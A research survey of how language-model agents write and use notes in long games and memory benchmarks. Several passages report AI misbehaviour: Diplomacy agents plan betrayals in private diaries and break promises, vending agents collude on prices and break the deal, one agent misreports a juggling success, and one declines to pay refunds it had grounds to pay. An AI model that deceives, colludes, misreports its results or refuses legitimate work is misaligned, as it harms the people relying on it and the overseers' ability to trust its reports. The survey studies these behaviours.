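Advice from a weaker model can fill gaps in another model's play or interfere with it. Two other models played with GPT-4o-mini's contexts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had won about 32 per cent of its games without them, improved in all three games tested. Grok 4 Fast, which had won about 44 per cent, gained 23.3 points in Two Dollar but lost 8.0 in Briscola and 6.0 in Kuhn poker. *MEMO* suggests that the borrowed advice interfered with strategies that already worked, though losses of this size could also be due to chance.

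The note-writer in *From Player to Master* was trained by writing notes for Qwen2.5-14B, but its notes also helped a stronger and much larger player, Qwen3-235B, raising its margin in rock-paper-scissors from 0.44 to 3.27 rounds. The note-writer based these notes on the larger model's own games, so the result shows that skill at writing notes can transfer to another player, but not that existing notes can.

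*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) tested more recent models, but in games without a strategic opponent. Li and colleagues wrote 20 text games whose rules the player must discover over repeated attempts. In one, the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. The seven models tested had file tools and could consult their earlier attempts. For some games, they compared a fixed version with one that kept the underlying rules but changed the characters, objects or layout on each attempt.

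Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.10 points per attempt when the game stayed the same and by 3.51 when its details changed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate fell from 4.90 to 2.23, and for GPT-5.6 Sol from 3.72 to 1.78. Qwen 3.8 Max improved slightly faster when the details changed. In the office game, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Some agents that transferred poorly had remembered which menu item worked and chose the same position after the menu changed.

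Written lessons were not always the best way to keep this experience. Kimi K3 averaged 31.9 points with nothing from earlier attempts, 40.4 with written reflections in the style of *Reflexion*, and 48.0 with the complete record of its attempts. For Opus 5, the averages were 36.6, 48.8 and 48.2, so reflections did as well as the full record. In a gem-making game, another method of drawing lessons from past attempts turned a single failure into a rule against many untested combinations, including one that would have succeeded. An agent with the full record could have seen that it had never tried those combinations.

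## Observed use of notes in long games

In some of the longest games that language-model agents have played, a single run took a day or more and thousands of model calls. Researchers usually watched an agent play with notes and did not run a version without them. Their records show what agents write down and how an error in the notes affects later play. The records rarely show how much the notes helped, because an agent's success may also come from its model, tools or instructions.

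### Private diaries in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each commanding the armies and fleets of a European power. Players negotiate, often in private, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player wins by controlling 18 supply centres, the provinces that sustain armies and fleets. An attack on a defended province usually needs support from a second unit, so players depend on promises of help, but the rules don't enforce those promises.

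*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy. In the benchmark, players exchanged three rounds of messages before each set of orders. A game could last until 1925 on its own calendar, or about 50 sets of movement orders. Each agent keeps a private diary, a list of goals, and a rating of every other power on a five-step scale from "enemy" to "ally".

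The agent updates these notes after negotiating and before it moves. For each update, it receives the board, a summary of its diary, the latest messages, and its current goals and labels. It then summarises the talks, states what it intends to do next, and revises the goals and labels. The prompt warns that the agent will not see the full log of the talks when it chooses its orders, so it must pass on anything important to its "future self".

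The action call then shows the agent its recent diary entries. An old promise can affect the orders only if a recent entry, a goal or a label reflects it. However, the printed template for this call also has a place for the latest messages, so it is unclear how far the diary replaced them.

In one game, Kimi-K2 played France and a smaller model, Devstral-Small, played Italy. In autumn 1906, France threatened war unless Italy pulled back two armies, and announced that it would move an army into Tuscany. Italy complied, but France attacked in spring 1908. France wrote in its diary that "Moving A TUS to ROM disrupts Italy's southern holdings", referring to a move by its army from Tuscany to Rome. The printed passage gives only military reasons for the attack and does not mention the agreement.

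When agents write in their diaries that they plan to break a promise, they are partly answering a question from the designers. In the update prompt, the designers ask agents to list the moves they have agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them", and in the standard instructions they tell agents to expand aggressively.

The labels are simple opponent models, like the reputations that Avalon players recorded. Two players often disagreed about their relationship. In more than 40 per cent of cases, GPT-4o rated the other power lower than that power rated it. Llama 4 Maverick rated the other power higher in about 40 per cent of cases; for example, it might label a player an ally when that player labelled it only friendly. Almost every model rated the others as more hostile when it held more supply centres.

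### Broken promises and missing comparisons

Duffy and colleagues measured how often agents kept their promises. Four models each played eight games as France. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in their messages, and another checked these against the orders that followed. The table shows the percentage of promises each model broke, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To attack together | To support a unit |
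|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 34 | 25 | 62 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 10 | 60 | 66 |
| Kimi-K2 | 49 | 30 | 62 | 72 |
| Mistral Small | 29 | 23 | 78 | 76 |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would limit them most, but some of the promises may have been broken by mistake. An agent can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, whereas keeping a promise of support requires writing one particular order correctly. The models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong.

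The diaries could help to separate mistakes from lies. An agent that wrote that it would honour an agreement and then gave the wrong order probably made a mistake, while one that wrote that it would not honour it lied. The judge's instructions cover only the promises and the orders, not the intentions stated in the diaries. Shi and colleagues compared intentions with actions in shorter games, using the private plans that agents wrote each round.

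None of these experiments removed the diary. In the closest test, the experimenters removed the record of earlier orders from the transcript and replayed one turn many times, with Devstral-Small playing all seven powers. They had noticed that models tended to be influenced by orders from previous rounds. Play improved without the record, in that more of the new orders succeeded.

Another comparison tested play with and without negotiation. Without messages, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, in games where typical scores were between 30 and 40. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points and could easily have been due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. If so, a note that calls another power an ally might lead an agent to take less territory. But removing negotiation removes both the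 talks and any notes about them, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of notes.

The replay method would suit implantation, the technique Fish and colleagues used in their pricing game. An experimenter could replace the diary's account of an ally at a saved turn and compare the orders given with and without the change. Replaying one turn uses about an eightieth of the tokens of a complete game, so a large sample would be practical.

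### Four agents in Minecraft

In Minecraft, players gather materials, make tools and explore a world of blocks. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents controlled their characters by writing short programs. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

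Each agent had a lasting memory with a private part and a part that the whole team could read. Only the private part counts as a notes store here. The system condensed an agent's context when it grew too long, so agents were instructed to save anything they would still need, including unfinished work and next steps. They were also instructed to record how the game worked, along with strategies and workarounds, so that they would not get stuck on the same problem twice.

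The agents recorded quirks of their tools in the shared memory and told each other where chests, portals and dangers were. They also stored knowledge as code. Nineteen minutes into the game, an agent called gyldenia warned the others about a fault in the crafting command and explained how to avoid it. A helper function containing the fix later appeared in 655 programs, and all four agents wrote some of them. An agent that calls the function gets the fix even if it no longer remembers the fault.

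The team lit the portal to the dragon's island after 13 hours and 17 minutes. The dragon then killed the agents 69 times. Between attempts, the agents wrote down rules, such as never waiting on the arrival platform and approaching the dragon only when it had landed. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that crystals on ten pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and worked out how to reach them by stacking dirt. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next four hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

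For nearly eight hours, the team collected sensible rules for surviving the fight, but the main obstacle to winning remained. The rules may still have been necessary, since agents had to survive long enough to climb the pillars. A single run without a comparison group cannot show whether they were.

The run also cannot show how much the notes contributed overall. The agents made about 24,000 model calls and read 1.35 billion tokens, an average of roughly 56,000 per call, so they normally had a lot of text besides the notes. They could talk to each other, reuse saved code and draw on what the model had learned about Minecraft in training. Faldor and colleagues mention another project, in which a single agent running on Claude Opus 5 killed the dragon too. That agent used 37 ready-made Minecraft tools and played at a higher difficulty, so comparing the two runs would not show how much the shared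 memory helped.

### Plans and status reports

Models given the same opportunity to write notes can write very different ones. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compares memory entries by Gemini and Gemma, two families of Google models, in a game in which a warrior, a forager and a miner gather resources together. In the printed example, Gemini wrote a plan for particular turns. It recorded the team's current action, predicted what a teammate would ask for, scheduled a transfer of materials and prepared for a penalty that warriors face when crafting.

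Gemma's notes mostly described the current state of the game. At step 473 of one run, it noted its position, a stone in its way, its next move, and that one teammate was searching while another slept. Such a note adds little if the next turn displays positions again. A scheduled transfer is more useful to record, because the agent would otherwise have to work it out again. But Gemini and Gemma differ in many other ways, so a difference in their results could not be attributed to their notes.

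### Experienced agents against newcomers

The clearest comparison comes from *Is this machine playing?*, in which thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 spent 30 hours on small simulated islands, one agent to an island. Each island had platforms of various heights, including a tall one called the Spire. It also had 12 cubes, a rock and a ring that the agent could carry, stack and throw. The agents had no task, but a program prompted them to continue whenever they stopped.

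Every hour, the experimenters returned the island to its starting state and cleared the agent's context, leaving only its files. Five minutes before each reset, the agent received an instruction to update its memory. The experimenters chose hourly resets because agents that relied on automatic summaries became idle after a few hours.

The agents built towers, drew pictures with the cubes and invented sports, and they filled their files with what they learned. One agent wrote down a route up the Spire in ten numbered steps with coordinates, and recorded how high a block flew when thrown at different speeds. The files grew at a roughly steady rate, and agents seldom deleted anything.

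The experimenters then gave each agent one hour in a fresh copy of the island to complete a task. Thirteen new agents with the same model and tools but empty memory files attempted the same tasks.

| Task | Agents with notes from 30 hours | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
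| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar to newcomers, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | All built more than 4 blocks |

If experience made no difference, a gap as large as eight agents to two, in either direction, would arise about 4 per cent of the time. Two towers is a sensible dividing line because the island starts with 12 cubes, enough for two towers of five. To build a third, an agent must make more cubes by throwing the rock hard at something. Almost all the experienced agents had discovered this in their 30 hours, while newcomers had to discover it during the test, as at least one did.

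Experience gave agents no clear advantage in the contest to build the tallest tower. An agent may be able to learn to stack blocks within the hour, so earlier notes would save it little time.

Both groups had the same model, tools and general instructions, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the Minecraft and Diplomacy records. According to the paper, the groups differed only in their memory files. However, the agents had also saved scripts during their 30 hours, and if these stayed in the workspace, some of the advantage could have come from saved code. The comparison is also between notes and no earlier experience, so it does not show whether notes work better than another record of the same 30 hours.

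The island was well suited to notes because its physics never changed. A correct lesson about the physics from the first hour still held in the thirtieth, whereas a lesson about an opponent can stop being true when the opponent adapts.

The results also apply only to one model. The experimenters ran five GPT-5.5 agents and five Kimi K2.6 agents on the island for 30 hours, and both groups tried a much narrower range of activities. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files, and their notes grew more slowly. The paper does not report results on the four tasks for these agents.

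### Erasing one belief at a time

To find out which notes mattered, the experimenters chose three experienced agents and erased every mention of one belief from each agent's memory files. They ran the original and edited versions five times on each task.

| Agent | Belief erased | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 | Throwing the rock hard makes new cubes | Built two five-block towers on average instead of six |
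| Agent 7 | Build towers by throwing blocks, because placing them is unreliable | Built taller towers |
| Agent 1 | Jumping before a throw sends the block much higher | Took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire, but put more objects there in the other task |

Agent 2's scores on the other three tasks did not change. This makes it unlikely that the editing disrupted the agent in general, and it links one skill to one set of notes. Like the implanted sentences in the pricing game, the erasures show that the agent acted on its notes, but they also measure the result of a whole hour's work, not only the next move.

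Agent 1's results show that even a true note can do harm. The jumping throw works and is by far the quickest way to get one block onto the Spire, but it seems to be a poor choice for moving many objects. Without the note, the agent apparently went back to carrying objects up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable. Its notes had emphasized the throw without making clear when to use another method.

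The five runs for each version all started from the same agent's files, so they repeatedly test three histories and provide little evidence of how often such effects occur. The experimenters also selected these agents because their notes contained something interesting. Three agents and four tasks gave 12 comparisons, and about one in 20 comparisons would appear significant by chance. The changes in tower-building and throwing are still convincing, because one would predict them from the erased text.

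### How a false belief survives

Agent 7's belief that placing blocks does not work was wrong from the moment it was written, unlike the outdated facts that memory benchmarks often test. The agent knew how to make extra cubes, but it was among the weakest tower-builders in its group because it threw blocks into position. Such a belief might begin with failures like those in a newcomer's log. During the tower test, one of the newcomer's blocks landed beside the tower. The newcomer tried again, found that the height in the command had to be exact, and finished the tower. An agent that stopped after the failures could easily conclude that placing blocks does not work.

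Agent 12 made a more serious mistake. It recorded that a jump lifts the body by about two centimetres and is useless for climbing, and marked this as "verified". Later it called climbing "a dead end" and told itself not to waste time on it. The other 12 agents had all recorded that a jump combined with a command to move gets them onto higher platforms. Agent 12 never reached one, either in its 30 hours or in the later tests. It spent most of its time arranging cubes on the ground, which it did in 25 consecutive sessions.

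The file's instructions to rewrite false beliefs and to separate what the agent had verified from what it suspected should have guarded against this. But an agent disproves a belief only if it does something that could reveal the error, and agent 12's note advised against trying. Lee's pricing agents similarly kept their prices at 3.00 and so never learned that a lower price would have earned more.

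The experimenters did not erase agent 12's note, so its effect is less certain than the effect of agent 7's note. Agent 12 might have preferred drawing to climbing anyway. But it stayed on the ground even in tests that rewarded getting objects onto the Spire, which makes the note a likely cause.

A false belief can also come from training. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run of the video game Pokémon, using a set-up by the independent developer Joel Zhang, in which the agent searched for an item called TEA. Players need that item in a later remake, but it does not exist in the version Gemini was playing. The report uses the term "context poisoning" for cases in which false information gets into the agent's goals and its summary of the game. The agent may then take a long time to recover, because every turn it rereads the error and a goal that appears to confirm it. Failed searches do little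 to correct the belief in this case, since the item could always be somewhere the agent has not looked.

Agents sometimes correct themselves. Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that it could not place the rock. In its second hour it tried again at a greater height and succeeded, then used the rock as a step to reach the top of the Spire. Its original note was about as confident as agent 12's, but unlike agent 12, it tried the action again.

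Agent 10 corrected a false success. After its program reported ten successful cycles of catching and rethrowing two blocks, it recorded that it had learned to juggle them and built a monument to celebrate. A longer test then reported 50 cycles in 2.4 seconds, although a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent realised that it had been grabbing each block again almost as soon as it let go. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

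The design of the agent's memory made this correction harder to preserve. The rules forbade agents to rewrite or delete old entries in the episodic file, which records events, so the one-line summary of the juggling success stayed there and returned to the prompt after every reset. The agent could add a later entry contradicting it, but would then have to read both and recognise which was right.

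*Is this machine playing?* suggests letting several agents share their beliefs, because different agents made different mistakes. Twelve agents could have told agent 12 that jumping works. The Minecraft team's experience gives some support to this idea. One second after burning to death, one of its agents reported returning with 12 portions of blaze powder, a material the team needed. Gyldenia pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. That error was easy to catch because it conflicted with the game's public record. A mistaken rule about how the game works would be harder for teammates to spot, and in a shared memory it could mislead all four agents.

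## Benchmarks of notes in other multi-step tasks

Outside games, researchers can give one model several kinds of memory and test each on the same tasks. Most of these tasks have a correct answer, so researchers can tell whether memory improved an agent's decisions or only changed them. Many of these memory systems retrieve selected entries instead of showing the agent a single page of notes.

### Linked tasks in MemoryArena

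*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 701 tasks, each a chain of 2 to 16 subtasks that the agent tackles in separate sessions. In the shopping tasks, the agent buys six products one at a time, and each must suit the earlier ones. To choose a wall mount for a television, for example, it must remember that it bought a compact soundbar. In the travel tasks, five to eight people join a trip one after another, with requests such as a dinner that costs at least 10 per cent more than Zoey's lunch. In other tasks, the agent does a web search with conditions added step by step, or works through the lemmas of a research paper in mathematics or physics.

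The table shows GPT-5-mini's results, in per cent, with the full record of earlier sessions, with each of five systems that condense the record into their own entries, and with each of four systems that retrieve passages from it.

| Memory of earlier sessions | Shopping subtasks completed | Travel constraints met | Web searches solved | Mathematics solved | Physics solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
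| Full record | 58 | 52 | 6 | 21 | 50 |
| Condensing systems | 27–50 | 0–36 | 10–24 | 11–19 | 25–45 |
| Retrieval systems | 52–56 | 45–51 | 4–28 | 18–25 | 40–60 |

Condensed memory beat the full record only in web search, where tasks produced about 122,000 tokens on average, three times as many as in shopping or travel. The physics results come from just 20 tasks.

Du cites MemoryArena for a much larger benefit, reporting that task completion fell from over 80 per cent to roughly 45 per cent when long context alone replaced an active memory agent. The conference version of the MemoryArena paper contradicts this. Averaged over the five kinds of task, GPT-5-mini solved 16 per cent with the full record and 12 to 14 per cent with the condensing systems, and no method exceeded 20 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 89 per cent of travel constraints with the full record but only 12 and 15 per cent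 with two condensing systems. In web search the order was reversed, with 6 per cent for the full record and 21 and 23 per cent for the same two systems.

Two of the travel chains show how a summary can help or hurt. In one, an agent with about 3,000 characters of condensed memory chose a breakfast in the right price range, while an agent with 20,000 characters of history chose one at less than half the required price. In the other, the condensed memory omitted the trip's dates and starting city, and the agent searched for flights from New York on the wrong day.

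Better notes would not solve most of these tasks. He et al. gave agents the correct results of earlier subtasks and a short account of how to reach them. This raised success by 16 percentage points in mathematics, but by no more than 5 points in shopping, travel or web search. Similarly, Qwen2.5-14B kept losing at poker even after receiving an exact description of its opponent's strategy. A weak agent may gain nothing measurable from any memory. On the travel tasks in *Harness the Memory* (2026), Qwen3-8B met between 2.6 and 4.0 per cent of the constraints with every method tested.

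### When stored facts become false

In MemoryArena, the result of an earlier subtask stays true. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested memory in a task where the right answer changes without warning. An agent chooses a tool for each job and can store what worked. Each run has 160 jobs in four phases of 40. The right tool is stable in the first phase, drifts a little in the second, reverses in the third and returns in the fourth. The agent never learns which phase it is in. The table shows success during the reversal, averaged over 50 runs.

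| Rule for updating memory | Success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Append-only: keep every entry | 21.0% |
| Last write wins: a new success replaces the old entry for that kind of job | 21.0% |
| Reactive forgetting: clear the memory after a failure | 79.6% |
| Reset at the exact moment of change, which a real agent could not know | 81.2% |
| TEPA: withdraw an entry when results contradict it | 95.0% |

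Old entries did harm because they recommended a tool that no longer worked, whereas an agent without memory did not start from a wrong answer. Under last-write-wins, only a success could replace an entry, but an agent that followed the old entry kept failing and so never had a success to record. Rules that preferred recent or relevant entries did not help either, and both stayed near 21 per cent.

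TEPA counts the results that support an entry, s, and those that contradict it, f. It withdraws the entry if (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) falls below 0.3 after at least five results, or if fewer than 34 per cent of at least three recent results were successes. The second condition matters more for a well-established entry, because after 20 successes an entry would need 49 failures to meet the first. TEPA's 95 per cent success rate corresponds to about two failures in 40 jobs before the agent recovered. The overall averages imply that append-only memory did about 2 points better than TEPA in the other three phases, so withdrawing entries lowered performance only slightly when the world was mostly stable.

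A fixed program, rather than a language model, chose the tools in this test. The results therefore show what each rule does to an agent that obeys its memory, whereas a model might notice repeated failures and try something else. Zhou and colleagues also ran a question-answering test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in which the text stated the new facts directly. Append-only memory scored 58.3 per cent, while last write wins and TEPA both scored 89.0. Simple replacement is enough when the new fact is stated, but not when the agent has to infer it from failures.

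*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested language models that had to act on changing facts. For example, a customer might agree to a refund in one session, renegotiate the amount in another, and ask for payment in a third. The figures below are from tasks that required the latest value, and cover three models and three kinds of work.

| Memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 0–5% |
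| Full transcript | 100% |
| Retrieval of similar passages | 30–95% |
| Facts stored by subject, with new values replacing old ones | 70–100% |
| Summary that a model rewrites after every session | 80–100% |

The rewritten summary is the closest of these to the notes of a game-playing agent with an update call. It stayed current because the model tended to keep only the latest value at each rewrite. Retrieval returned old and new values together, and GPT-4.1-mini acted on the right value in only 30 of the 55 cases where retrieval supplied it. Summaries did worse on customer-support tasks that needed several facts at once, where GPT-4.1-mini completed 30 per cent of tasks with a summary, 60 per cent with the transcript and 80 per cent with stored facts.

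An agent may fail a task because it refuses to rely on a fact it remembers. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75 per cent of the renegotiated refunds when it had the full transcript. It quoted the right amounts but sometimes declined to pay, because the only evidence for those amounts was its own earlier confirmations of what the customer had said. That caution may be sensible in customer service.

Correcting a fact in an agent's memory leaves the conclusions the agent drew from it unchanged. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), accuracy was 90.7 per cent when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory beside the corrected fact, and 99.6 per cent without it. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1 per cent, so the drop came from the conclusion's content rather than the extra text. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that finds it misrecorded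 round 2 would also have to remove any conclusion based on that record, such as a note that B cannot be trusted.

### What frequent rewriting loses

Rewriting notes removes old errors, but it can also remove information the agent still needs. *AMBER* (2026) compares web-browsing agents that overwrote their notes at every step with agents that only added entries. Among the agents that overwrote their notes, 25.6 per cent of runs still had an error message in memory at the second step, and fewer than 1 per cent did at the fifth. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added entries.

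*AtomMem* (2026) compares two rules for rewriting stored facts in a test on long conversations. The broader rule rewrites a fact whenever new information concerns the same subject, and the narrower rule does so only when new information contradicts it. The broader rule led to 959 rewrites and the narrower one to 301, and the narrower rule produced better answers to every type of question.

A more capable model can write worse notes. In *StaleBench* (2026), one model merged separate statements into short biographies, such as a list of every team a motorcycle racer had ridden for. A reader answered 61.3 per cent of questions correctly from these entries, and 83.3 per cent from the shorter entries of a smaller model. In another system, a model chose which existing facts to keep each time a new one arrived. It deleted facts about unrelated subjects, and 13.3 per cent of facts no longer turned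 up in searches.

Mishra and Mishra's summaries may have avoided such losses because their chains lasted only four to six sessions. In a hundred-round game, an agent would probably do better to keep a dated list of events that it never edits and revise only its conclusions.

### A simulated vending business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each model a simulated vending machine, $500 and a $2 daily fee to pay. The model orders goods from suppliers by email, stocks the machine and sets prices, for up to 2,000 messages. It sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. To make up for this, it can save notes in a scratchpad, a key-value store and a database that it can search by meaning.

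Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing its five runs with an average worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. It wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one back. Backlund and Petersson suggest that the writing may still have helped it reason. Each summary also stayed in the visible history until newer text pushed it out, so the agent could see recent summaries without opening the scratchpad.

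Every model had runs that collapsed. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such failures and when the visible history filled up, and concluded that memory limits did not cause them. All the models had the same notes tools, so comparing the models does not measure the value of notes.

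*AutoVend* (2026) describes a second version of the benchmark that runs for a simulated year and has an Arena in which several agents compete with one machine each. Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a competition with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Competition probably lowered that figure, so it is not directly comparable with the human estimate.

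The three models could email each other under pseudonyms. After learning that their machines would compete on a busy street in San Francisco, they began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Unlike the agents of Fish and colleagues, which kept prices high without any messages, these agents broke an explicit agreement. Because they made their deals by email, the results provide little evidence about what private notes add to price-fixing.

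### Notes or a search of the log

An agent could search a complete record of its work when it needs something, instead of deciding in advance what to write down. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) compared these approaches using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model with room for about 33,000 tokens. In each design below, the model writes a summary when its context fills up and continues from there. One design adds a notepad, an archive and a searchable message history. The other adds a plain text file of everything so far, in which the agent can search for a word or pattern or count matching lines. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent before and after reinforcement learning.

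| Task | Summary only | Summary, notepad and archive | Summary and log search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching three questions together | 45.2 → 38.1 | 34.4 → 39.9 | 40.9 → 46.9 |
| Explaining events in another agent's record | 41.7 → 45.2 | 46.1 → 45.4 | 45.8 → 46.1 |
| Recalling exact values | 10.9 → 13.9 | 95.8 → 99.9 | 93.9 → 97.4 |
| Finding and counting log entries | 6.6 → 6.6 | 48.9 → 50.0 | 75.0 → 95.3 |

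Log search was far better than summaries for exact details, and it used only 19 per cent more tokens on the last two tasks. On questions about another agent's record, it made little difference and used 2.3 times as many tokens. Many of those questions concerned causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve.

It is unclear how much log search helps with the research questions. Yang and colleagues report that, after training, the agent with log search scored 8.8 points higher than the summary-only agent and used 6 per cent more tokens. But the summary-only agent was 4.3 points ahead before training, and its score fell with training. The best score with log search is only 1.7 points above the best with summaries alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance on 828 questions.

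*FlexA-Mem* (2026) compares memory systems under fixed token budgets. For recalling facts, keyword search of the raw history was the strongest simple method, and adding a timeline written by a model helped little. But when agents had to complete tasks in a set of simulated apps, most of the system's success seems to have come from that timeline. With 4,000 tokens, the system that included it beat the strongest alternative and did not differ significantly from an agent with the full history. A written account may therefore help an agent decide what to do next even when it is a poor source of facts.

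A weakness of search is that the agent must know what to look for. *Recall or Recheck?* (2026) tests agents on changing mobile apps. One memory system had stored 98 per cent of the records the agent needed, but Qwen3.8-Max retrieved only 18 per cent of them. Agents succeeded in 56.3 per cent of tasks with simple retrieval and 57.5 per cent with the best model-written memory.

Stronger models may be better at searching the log. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post for the company Hatchery, Kumar (2026) argues that notes consolidated from the log add nothing for strong models that can query it directly. Yang and colleagues tested only one small model, so their results don't show whether Kumar is right.

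### Training agents to write and use notes

He and colleagues suggest that memory systems helped so little in MemoryArena partly because nobody had trained the agents to use them. Yang and colleagues trained each of their designs on 4,000 practice episodes, rewarding good answers but giving no separate reward for good summaries or searches. Training raised accuracy at finding and counting log entries by 20.3 points. The same training lowered the summary-only agent's accuracy on research questions by 7.1 points, so rewarding good answers does not reliably produce better summaries.

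Du describes Agentic Memory, a system whose developers trained a model to treat storing, retrieving, updating, summarising and discarding information as actions. Without being told to, the model learned to summarise before its context was full.

Training can also be limited to the writer, as in *From Player to Master*, or to the reader. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), a post by the company Engram about its own system, describes training the reader. One agent wrote notes on a large collection of work documents, and Engram trained another model, which never wrote any, to use them. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 points across three collections. The trained model kept an advantage after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, which suggests that it had learned to use notes in general rather than just memorising their contents.

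### What may carry over to repeated games

The results on exact recall should apply to long games where an agent needs an accurate count of defections, since Yang and colleagues' summary-only agents were very poor at counting. Even when the whole transcript fits in the prompt, a search tool that counts might make fewer errors than a model reading 100 lines. To preserve a secret plan, the log would have to include the agent's private writing as well as the moves.

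In repeated games, too, agents probably fail to use some of the information they have. The same failure appeared in tasks involving refunds, travel plans and poker, and it does not depend on whether the other side adapts.

Rules for discarding old notes are harder to transfer. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the right tool changed on a schedule, whatever the agent did, but an opponent in a repeated game can choose its moves to avoid triggering the rule. Suppose A cooperates whenever its notes contain the entry "B cooperates", and withdraws that entry under TEPA's thresholds. If B defects in every third round, two thirds of the results still support the entry, so it stays. With the usual payoffs, B averages 3.67 points per round and A averages 2.

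An opponent can also change strategy without any visible change in its moves. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) uses the term "trigger blindness" for memory that updates only when a new observation arrives and so misses changes that produce none. If B stops punishing defections, A will see no sign of it while both players cooperate. Keeping a note until a move contradicts it does have one advantage, because A's note that B punishes defection survives long periods of cooperation, whereas deleting entries by age would remove it.

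When B defects, it could be retaliating, making a mistake or starting to exploit A. *Belief Memory* (2026) provides some evidence for recording more than one explanation. In household tasks where agents could see only part of their surroundings, keeping only the most likely conclusion made them overconfident and less successful. A game-playing agent could record both "B is retaliating" and "B has turned hostile", with a rough probability for each, and choose a move that would help show which is true.

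The accuracy of notes is a less reliable guide to their usefulness in games than in other multi-step tasks. A more complete record nearly always helps an agent that has to pay the right refund, but in several social dilemmas longer transcripts made agents cooperate and earn less. Gains from training may also shrink once the other side learns. The trained note-writer won less at poker when its opponent kept notes too.
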